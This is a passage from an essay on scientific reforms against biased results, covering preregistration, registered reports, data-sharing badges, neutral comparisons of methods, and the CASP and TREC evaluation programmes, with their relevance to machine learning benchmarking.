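The outcomes that trials measured also changed. By a rough sort of the listed trials, 16 of the 30 earlier ones used a measure such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Drugs often improve such measures without preventing heart attacks. But the change in outcomes doesn't explain why fewer trials showed a benefit, because the number also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

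Timing is a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Thirteen of the 25 later trials came out before 2005, and only one of them showed a benefit, so the editors' rule can't have caused the fall. Eighteen had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their investigators probably registered partway through. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, it's impossible to separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that happened around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but these trials can't show how much.

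Outside medicine, researchers call the practice preregistration, and it is mostly voluntary. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024 and found that 10% were preregistered. Among articles with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the preregistered ones and 57% of the others.

The gap may be small because authors don't keep to their plans. Of the 134 preregistered articles with a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had registered a different hypothesis or none. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson's team found the same problem in research on the brain's electrical activity, where only 15 of 92 published studies had fully followed their registrations. Clayson thinks busy researchers give low priority to reporting small changes, and he doesn't suspect fraud.

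### Accepting a study before its results exist

Registration stops an author from quietly switching outcomes, but a journal can still reject the paper because the result is dull. Registered reports, which the neuroscience journal *Cortex* and two psychology journals began to offer in 2013, deal with this by moving the decision:

1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting the data.
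2. Reviewers assess the plan and can ask for changes while there is still time to make them.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds. This promise is called in-principle acceptance.
4. The authors register the plan, do the study and submit the full paper, with any unplanned analyses labelled as such.
5. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the evidence supports their conclusions. They can't reject the paper because of its results, or reopen the argument about its methods.

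The format partly addresses the problem in Gross and Bergstrom's model, where a scientific community has to reward success because it can't see how carefully someone worked. Under this format, reviewers see the plan and later check that the researchers followed it, so they can reward good work even when it is unlucky.

The main evidence that registration and results-blind review change what journals publish is *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021). The study compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. According to an earlier version, *Positive result rates in psychology*, the ordinary papers came from a search for phrases such as "test the hypothesis", and partial support counted as positive.

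If unpublished failures were the whole explanation and both groups had tested equally likely hypotheses, journals would have published all 44 successes but only about two of the 56 failures from every 100 ordinary studies. That is hard to believe, so something else must have contributed. Researchers in the ordinary studies may have adjusted their analyses or hypotheses after seeing the data.

The two groups also differed from the start, because authors choose the format. A researcher with a risky idea has more reason to want a guarantee of publication, and one who dislikes massaging data may be drawn to registered reports anyway. About half the hypotheses in registered reports come from replications of earlier studies, and many replications fail. Replications can't account for the whole gap, however. If the original half had succeeded 96% of the time, the overall rate would have been at least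 48% even if every replication had failed. (The estimate of one half covers several fields, so this is only approximate.)

The 96% would be suspect even without the comparison. Studies are often designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, so even if every hypothesis were true, about a fifth of such studies would fail to confirm theirs. Bennett and colleagues make this argument about sports science, and it is stronger for psychology, where the rate is higher, although counting partial support makes a high rate easier to reach. The ordinary literature is therefore almost certainly too positive, but the 52-point gap probably overstates the format's own effect.

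Preregistration without guaranteed publication seems to be associated with a smaller difference. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two comparisons in psychology that mixed ordinary preregistered papers with registered reports.

| Comparison | Positive results with a plan fixed in advance | Positive results without one |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
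| Toth and colleagues, both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz, both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | 45% | 57% |

Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as a positive result, but Bennett and colleagues did not. If Bennett and colleagues had counted it, their figures would have been 72% and 85%, and the gap would have stayed about the same.

### Better studies, but not many of them

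Publishing more negative results is an improvement only if the studies are good. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a test in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports much more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. Half the pairs of registered reports and ordinary papers shared a lead author or a journal, which removes some of the differences between the people who use each format. But nobody assigned authors to a format at random, so the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) calls the study observational.

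Chambers and Tzavella report that other researchers could reproduce the published numbers in 57% of 35 registered reports with open data and code, compared with 31% in an earlier set of ordinary articles. The researchers still couldn't reproduce the results of the other 15 registered reports from the papers' own data. A preliminary analysis of 70 registered reports found that they attracted about as many citations as comparable papers, or slightly more. Chambers helped create the format and edits registered reports at several journals, so he has a stake in its success, though he and Tzavella discuss its weaknesses at length.

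Young researchers seem willing to submit registered reports. PhD students and postdocs led 78% of those submitted to *Cortex*, compared with 67% of ordinary articles. A student gains the most from knowing, before she spends a year on a study, that a journal will publish it.

Yet few people use the format. Hardwicke and Ioannidis, in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, counted 91 journals offering it in February 2018, and 91 completed reports. Chambers and Tzavella later counted 295 journals and 483 completed reports, but only 81 of those journals had published any. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* found 278 journals in July 2023, and *Practical routes to preregistration* puts the latest figure at over 300. The counts may follow different rules, but they suggest that growth in the number of journals has slowed.

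Time is probably one obstacle to registered reports. Reviewing the plan typically delays the research by several months, which is a lot for someone on a short contract. Clinical researchers can also face a journal and an ethics committee that each want changes to the same protocol. As an alternative, *PLOS One* lets authors publish a study protocol, a paper describing planned research. Soper, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2026), in *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale*, report that the journal has published 2,726 study protocols since 2021 but only 62 registered report articles since 2020. Researchers are evidently willing to write up their plans but may be less willing to wait for reviewers to approve them.

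A randomised trial would settle much of the argument about quality. According to HigherGov, a database of public spending, the US National Science Foundation awarded a grant for a randomised trial of registered reports, but no such trial seems to have reported results. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes a trial, under the same grant, of a lighter version of registered reports. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, some authors are promised publication once the journal approves their plan for the extra work. By the end of May 2025, the pilot had randomised 24 manuscripts, and only five had received a final decision. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review, found that only five of 105 studies of such reforms were randomised experiments.

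### Badges for sharing data

Badges take much less effort for a journal to introduce. In January 2014 *Psychological Science* began printing these small symbols on papers with open data, open materials or a preregistration. Authors could apply for a badge after their paper was accepted and had to show that they met the criteria.

Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016) studied how the badge affected sharing in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*. According to *What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?*, the share of the journal's articles reporting open data rose from 1.5% in the first half of 2012 to 39.4% in the first half of 2015. However, Hilda Bastian pointed out that the journal had made four other changes in 2014, a criticism that *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* repeats. If some of those changes also encouraged sharing, the badge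 could not have caused all of the rise.

Later results were less impressive. Data sharing at *Psychological Science* stopped rising in 2016. At *Biostatistics*, badges were associated with a rise of about 7.6% in data sharing and no detectable change in code sharing.

*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid and colleagues, 2020) was the first randomised trial of badges. Only one of its two groups of authors could earn a badge. *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review, reports that the badges did not motivate researchers to share data, and that few authors in either group did so. The trial would probably have detected an effect close to the size of Kidwell's, but it could have missed a small one.

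The two studies could both be right, because they measured different things. Kidwell's team compared a whole journal before and after it publicly changed its policy. A journal that advertises its support for open data may attract authors who already share their data, and other authors may start sharing after seeing badges on their colleagues' papers. Randomising authors within one journal removes the first effect, as a trial should, but it also removes most of the second, which might be how badges work, if they work at all.

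The settings differed too. Medical researchers often can't release patients' records, whatever the reward. *BMJ Open* already required a data sharing statement in every article, so the badge had less to add. On the evidence so far, a conference that introduced badges for validated metrics or error bars should expect a modest effect at best.

A badge also doesn't guarantee that the data is usable. When researchers tried to reproduce the results of 25 articles with open data badges from *Psychological Science*, they succeeded with nine on their own and six more with the authors' help. The main obstacle was unclear descriptions of the analysis.

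### Required steps and optional honours

Optional honours mainly appeal to people who were already inclined to do the work, and careful authors still spend time on it that competitors save by skipping it. A requirement removes that disadvantage, as data deposit rules did for structural biologists.

Uptake of registration varies widely. All the later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study were registered, but Soper and colleagues give a preregistration rate of 6.1% for *PLOS One*. Of the 19 sports science journals, eight required preregistration for clinical trials and none required it for all studies.

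But researchers tend to supply only what the editor checks. *BMJ Open* accepts a data sharing statement even if it says no data is available. An editor can confirm in seconds that a registration exists, but checking whether its hypothesis matches the one in the paper takes much longer. Most of the sports science papers would have failed that check. Registered reports make the comparison part of the reviewers' job, which helps explain why they seem to have a bigger effect and why fewer researchers want to use them.

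### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried the stricter version, in which reviewers accept the plan. After a small trial at a computer vision conference in 2019, they ran workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, the organisers objected to the pressure to beat the state of the art and to the waste when many groups repeat the same unpublished failure.

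According to the workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, authors in 2021 submitted a proposal of up to five pages, without results, by 19 September. They heard the decision in October, discussed their plans at the workshop in December, and had until 7 May 2022 to submit a full paper. Reviewers then checked mainly that the authors had made an honest attempt at the experiments they had promised.

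PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) lists 23 final papers, about 1% as many as the main conference accepted that year. In 2021 the organisers accepted ten proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* lists only three final papers, one of them about benchmarking. The workshop does not seem to have run at NeurIPS again.

Nobody seems to have published an explanation of why seven proposals never became final papers, but the incentives suggest one. The final papers appeared in a workshop volume, which counts for less in a job application than the main proceedings. An author whose experiment succeeded could do better by sending it to a leading conference, and one whose experiment failed would gain little from finishing the paper. If that is the reason, the workshop lost some of its best results as well as its worst. The teams may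 also just have run out of time.

Preregistration is also harder to enforce when experiments are quick. A machine learning researcher can run an experiment on a public dataset in a weekend and write the plan afterwards, whereas a clinical trial can't produce results before it has patients. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) therefore compares language research with epidemiology, where researchers also mostly analyse data instead of running trials.

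Much machine learning research is exploratory. Four of the researchers interviewed for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman and colleagues, 2023) thought preregistration could discourage people from choosing outcomes or metrics after seeing the results. But everyone interviewed saw at least one obstacle to widespread use, such as a conflict with the way people normally work.

Researchers can preregister on their own, but then they have to enforce the rules themselves. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) tested ways to shrink language models. Before each experiment, the researchers put their plan in a public, time-stamped file. They named one main metric and promised to publish negative results. They also wrote a program to enforce the registration rule, but never installed it where the project would use it, and they found no evidence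 that it had ever run. To their credit, they admitted this, but an outside reviewer would have been a more reliable check.

### Results-blind review for evaluation studies

Results-blind review avoids most of the practical problems. The authors finish the study first, and reviewers decide whether to accept it in principle from a version without the results. If they accept it, they then review the full paper. Researchers don't have to wait for approval before starting, which matters if the benchmark may be obsolete in 18 months. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) recommends results-blind review for research on search engines and similar systems. Chambers and Tzavella knew of at least 13 journals that offered it, mostly in psychology and management. But they point out that reviewers can't improve a finished study, and that authors can still choose which analyses to report.

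A hypothetical example shows what results-blind review could do for metrics. Suppose researchers test 100 metrics, of which 70 work and 30 don't. If reviewers accept 60% of the papers that expose a bad metric but only 20% of those that confirm a good one, they will publish 18 failures and 14 confirmations. A reader would conclude that more than half of metrics are faulty, when the true figure is 30%. If reviewers accepted the same number of papers without seeing the results, they would publish about 10 failures and 22 confirmations.

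*Cortex* offers a similar format for audits, the Verification Report, which reanalyses the data behind an earlier finding to see whether it holds up. Reviewers judge the plan without knowing the result. The same format would suit a study of a metric, because researchers can state in advance which systems they will score, whose ratings they will use and how much agreement will count as a pass.

Reviewers would still have to think the question is worth asking. Some journals that offer registered reports, including *Nature Human Behaviour*, judge a study's importance when they review the plan. A reviewer who finds it boring to check an old metric can reject the study at that stage.

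## How independent comparison became a funded job in other fields

Results-blind review can help a comparison of methods get published, but someone has to do the comparison first. In machine learning, that is usually the author of one of the methods, who may set up the rival methods badly, as happened in the work on film ratings. Researchers in bioinformatics, who write programs for analysing biological data, have measured how much such comparisons mislead. Structural biologists and search-engine researchers went further and found money for regular tests judged by people other than the methods' authors.

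### Authors who rank their own method first

Bioinformatics journals often require researchers who propose a new method to compare it with existing ones. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) complained in *The self‐assessment trap* that this forces researchers to be "judge, jury and executioner". The three surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, and found none that presented its method as good but not the best.

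Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. When authors used more than two, most methods failed to come first on all of them. This supports the advice in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* to report several criteria. It doesn't prove that the other authors hid bad results, because coming first on every metric gets harder as the number of metrics grows.

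Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a genomics meeting at which one speaker after another presented a program for matching short fragments of DNA to a genome. In every speaker's table, their own program came first and an existing program called Bowtie came second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. The speakers had much less reason to favour Bowtie over the other programs than to favour their own.

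Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) applied the same reasoning in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, a study of methods for cleaning up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. They searched 27 papers for pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither. Some of the later papers introduced a third method, but their authors had no obvious stake in which of the other two did better.

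The table shows how often the newer method came out ahead, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Unit of comparison | Paper introducing the newer method | Later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs of methods) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Newer methods were better on average, but much less reliably than the papers introducing them suggested. General progress can't explain the gap, because each row covers the same pairs of methods. If a newer method's true chance of winning were 64.3%, at least 18 wins out of 19 would occur about one time in 400. The real odds are less extreme because some of the comparisons come from the same papers, which is also why Buchka and colleagues gave no margins of error. The person who extracted the data also expected to find a bias and knew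 which papers were which, and the counts don't reflect how large each win was.

The gap can arise without authors cheating. A method that loses its first comparison may never be published, so some of the published ones were just lucky. Authors also know their own programs best. If a new method gives a terrible result, its author looks for a bug, but she may accept a terrible result from a rival method.

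### What a neutral comparison requires

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, found the same pattern in machine learning. They searched 5,100 articles from seven journals, including two leading machine learning journals, for papers on classifiers. Of the 55 that compared at least two methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method, and none of those papers reported that its new method did worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of those found no clear winner.

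Boulesteix and her colleagues asked for more papers of the second kind, which they called neutral comparison studies. They set three requirements:

1. The comparison is the main purpose of the paper, which doesn't set out to introduce a promising new method.
2. The authors are reasonably neutral. Someone who published her own method six months ago probably isn't.
3. The authors choose the metrics, methods and datasets in a rational way, for example by sampling datasets from the area of interest.

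In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (2017), Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier added that the people running a comparison should, at least as a group, know all the methods about equally well, though they admitted that this is very difficult. One solution is for experts in rival methods to do the comparison together, as they did in a study of two curve-fitting techniques.

Neutral authors can still produce an unreliable comparison. The median study in the 2013 survey used only five datasets, and the best method often differs between datasets, so a second team could easily rank a different method first. Boulesteix and colleagues therefore wanted several neutral comparisons of the same methods, which researchers could combine as doctors combine clinical trials.

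Users have few good substitutes for such studies. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* examined 153 papers that introduced tools for one common kind of genetic analysis, and only 61 included any validation. Most often, the validation was an argument that the results agreed with existing biological knowledge, which is fairly subjective. A tool's reputation doesn't help much either. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice* used neutral comparisons to show that continued work on a program was a better sign of accuracy than its citations or the journal that published it, which is some evidence that maintenance is worth funding.

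Accounts differ on how journals treated neutral comparisons. According to a 2011 post on Simply Statistics, journals usually welcomed papers on competition results, while Boulesteix and colleagues wrote two years later that many journals gave comparisons little consideration. In 2021, Buchka and colleagues reported that some journals, including *Genome Biology*, had begun to recognise neutral comparisons as valuable research. *Genome Biology* published that study, as well as Weber, Saelens and colleagues' *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2019). Nobody seems to have measured whether neutral comparisons have become more common since.

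### CASP and its unpublished structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the order of the amino acids. Since 1994, a programme called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested their predictions every two years:

1. Laboratories that are about to determine a structure offer it to the organisers and keep it confidential. According to Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, 56 laboratories in 15 countries were involved in 2024.
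2. The organisers publish the order of the amino acids, and research groups submit predicted shapes. In 2024, over 100 groups sent more than 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory's result. They work without knowing who made each prediction until they meet shortly before the conference.
4. The organisers release all the predictions and scores, and a journal publishes the assessments in a special issue.

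CASP doesn't let assessors compete in the category they judge. It lists them by name on its website, and they publish their assessments in the special issue. The laboratories that provide structures also get credit, because CASP invites them to co-author papers in the same issue. A laboratory that already planned to publish its structure gives up only a few months of secrecy.

This arrangement avoids the main difficulty of a neutral comparison. Each group runs its own method, so the assessors don't have to be experts in all of them and no group can complain that someone else set up its method badly. The answers are not yet public, so nobody can tune a method to them. However, a high score may reflect a team's skill or computing power as much as its method.

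*How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* quotes CASP co-founder John Moult as saying that the field would have pursued some fashionable ideas for years without clear evidence that they were "duds". Moult has an interest in defending CASP, but its most famous result is easier to check. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold regularly scored above 90 on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the laboratory structure. People would have doubted this result much more if the company had announced it from its own test.

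### CASP's funding trouble

The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has long funded CASP. The overview of the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), names no other funder. The NIH grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2024.

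At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or roughly $8,500 per target. This excludes the predictors' and assessors' time and, above all, the cost of the laboratory work. CASP has a steady supply of unseen answers only because other grants pay scientists to find them.

The project period on the grant record ended on 31 May 2025. Money was already short in September 2024, when the organisers warned that an "extremely tight funding situation" would probably prevent them from paying for successful predictors to attend the conference. On 19 July 2025, CASP's *Message Board* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind had made a one-time, unrestricted gift to help until CASP found longer-term funding again.

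CASP's 2026 round went ahead. Its prediction season had ended by 11 September, and the organisers scheduled the conference in Rome to begin on 30 November. CASP's website still names NIGMS as its sponsor, but there seems to be no announcement of a new long-term grant.

A past winner was now helping to pay for the contest. This is less worrying than OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, because CASP's laboratories keep their structures secret from all contestants, including the donor. As a further safeguard, the assessors don't know who made each prediction. A donor could still influence which kinds of problem CASP includes, though an unrestricted gift makes that harder.

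The greater risk is that the donor loses interest. In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team and that many of its members had moved on more than a year earlier. DeepMind had largely solved the problem it chose, so it has less reason to keep paying for a test of it.

### How TREC builds a test for search engines

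To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents it should find. In the early 1990s they had few large collections with this information, and the largest in common use held about 12,000 documents. A bigger one would have been a public good, so no company had much reason to build it.

Donna Harman, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was building a much larger document collection with money from DARPA. She persuaded DARPA to let other researchers use it. In 1992 NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) with about 750,000 documents.

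In TREC's original main task, NIST's assessors wrote 50 new topics each year, according to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. A topic describes what someone wants to find out. Participants ran their search engines on the topics and sent NIST a ranked list of documents for each one. The assessors then judged which documents were relevant, and NIST scored every list.

No assessor could read 750,000 documents for every topic, so NIST used pooling, in which assessors judge only the documents that the search engines rank highest. If 40 search engines each return their top 100 documents for a topic, the lists have 4,000 entries in total but overlap, leaving perhaps 1,500 different documents. At 30 seconds each, an assessor can judge these in about 12 hours, compared with 6,250 hours for the whole collection.

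Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. If a very different search engine later finds relevant documents that all 40 systems missed, it gets no credit for them. Pooling therefore works best when many different systems take part.

Researchers could keep using each year's topics and judgements after the conference. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) cites a study in which researchers ran successive versions of search systems on the 1992 collection. Most of the systems had improved significantly by 1997, and the researchers' own had improved by 20% to 25% a year.

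But authors can still choose weak baselines when they use a good public test. In 2009 Timothy Armstrong and colleagues examined a decade of papers that claimed improvements on TREC's older collections. They found that the scores showed no upward trend, because many authors had compared their systems with poor baselines. The collections had worked well at TREC, but authors were again running their own comparisons.

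TREC has had steadier funding than CASP. In the talk *TREC*, NIST researcher Voorhees points out that NIST has its own annual appropriation from Congress. From 1998 to 2009, annual spending on TREC stayed between $1.5 million and $2.2 million, adjusted for inflation.

### What TREC was worth

NIST paid RTI International, a research institute, to estimate TREC's economic return. Rowe and colleagues at RTI asked researchers directly how much value they got from TREC, a technique economists call contingent valuation. They received 404 responses but calculated the return only for the United States, where 93 respondents worked. Of those 93, 28 were at companies that accounted for 58% of American firms' research spending on search and similar technology, and 61 were at universities.

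The table gives their results for 1991 to 2009 in 2009 dollars. In the discounted figures, money in later years is worth less, discounted at 7% a year.

| | Total | Discounted to 1991 | Benefit per dollar of cost, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running and using TREC | $30.0 million | $15.9 million | |
| Benefit without extrapolation | $105.1 million | $53.3 million | $3.35 |
| Benefit extrapolated to other US organisations | $153.0 million | $80.7 million | $5.07 |

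These figures depend on what people said TREC was worth to them, and nobody had to pay the amount they named. The respondents were unusually keen users, since 91 of the 93 had used TREC's test collections. The calculation compares TREC with a world where no public agency supported such work. If companies had eventually shared a large collection, the true benefit would be smaller.

Still, TREC would have covered its costs even if the respondents had overstated the benefit threefold. The exact return is uncertain, but the conclusion that TREC was worth the money is fairly robust.

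The return also leaves out the benefit to people who use search engines. Respondents attributed 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC, and Rowe and colleagues converted that share into as many as 3.15 billion hours saved. That estimate deserves little weight, given what Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, told the RTI team. He praised TREC for reviving research on search, but said it had mattered less for web search since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up in size with those that companies used.

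Of the survey's 93 American respondents, 66 had used TREC's evaluation methods on data from elsewhere, so TREC supplied techniques as well as datasets. Of the 61 academics, 84% thought that taking part in TREC's workshops improved a student's job prospects. This is only their opinion, but it suggests that a well-known testing programme can help careers.

### Where this approach fails

Moult writes that protein structure was a good choice for CASP partly because the problem has a clear answer, which a laboratory can supply. TREC's assessors have to use more judgement, but they can usually agree on what a topic is about. Such a programme would be harder to run for a task like giving advice, where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

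A test can also stop being useful once methods succeed at its narrow task. The 2024 round of CASP suggested that progress had levelled off in some areas, and the organisers now concentrate on problems that current methods handle badly, such as how antibodies bind to their targets. As a rule of thumb, they tell laboratories that a structure AlphaFold3 can predict well is probably too easy. They say this narrower focus makes suitable structures harder to find.

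Choosing targets because AlphaFold3 fails on them will make it look worse, compared with other methods, than a random set would. The results can show which methods help with the hard cases, but they are a poor guide to which one a biologist should use for an ordinary protein. Still, a programme that holds a new round every year or two can change its tasks, unlike a fixed benchmark, which stays the same until someone replaces it.

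Both programmes also rely heavily on one source of money. CASP nearly lost its support when a grant ran out, and TREC depends on what Congress gives NIST. Having several funders would reduce this risk, although each might then expect the others to pay.

### Which parts machine learning has in 2026

Machine learning has every component of these programmes somewhere, but rarely all in one place.

| Component | CASP | TREC | Machine learning in 2026 |
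|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen test material | Unpublished structures | New topics | Some contests and private test sets |
| Judges without an entry | Independent assessors | NIST's assessors | Some contests, institutes and firms |
| Publication for the assessment | Journal special issue | Conference papers | The NeurIPS datasets track and journals such as TMLR |
| Stable funding | Grant, then a one-time gift | Annual government budget | Uncommon for comparisons of methods |

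TREC covers search, and the WMT metrics task does a similar job for translation metrics. In biology, CASP's organisers helped run a 2025 contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, in which entrants submitted programs for predicting the shape of RNA molecules.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge the same year. Entrants train models to predict how a human cell responds when researchers silence one of its genes. Chen reports that the organisers released data on 150 genes for training and used another 50 for a public leaderboard. They kept back 100 more for the final ranking, so a team would gain little by tuning its model to the leaderboard.

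Contests like these cover particular tasks, and the companies and governments that now buy AI evaluations mostly want to know about particular models. Testing a finished model can't show which training technique made it better. In 2024, a contest called AlgoPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, compared training algorithms under common rules. Most kinds of method have no such contest, so readers still depend on the author's own comparison.

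Cost is probably not the main obstacle. TREC's first 19 years cost less than half of what LMArena raised from investors in 2025, even after adjusting for inflation. But machine learning has few equivalents of the laboratories that supply CASP with new answers from their own research. Programming contests and software projects provide some new problems for free. For many other tasks, someone would have to pay experts to write and check new questions for every round, and no single company has much reason to do so.
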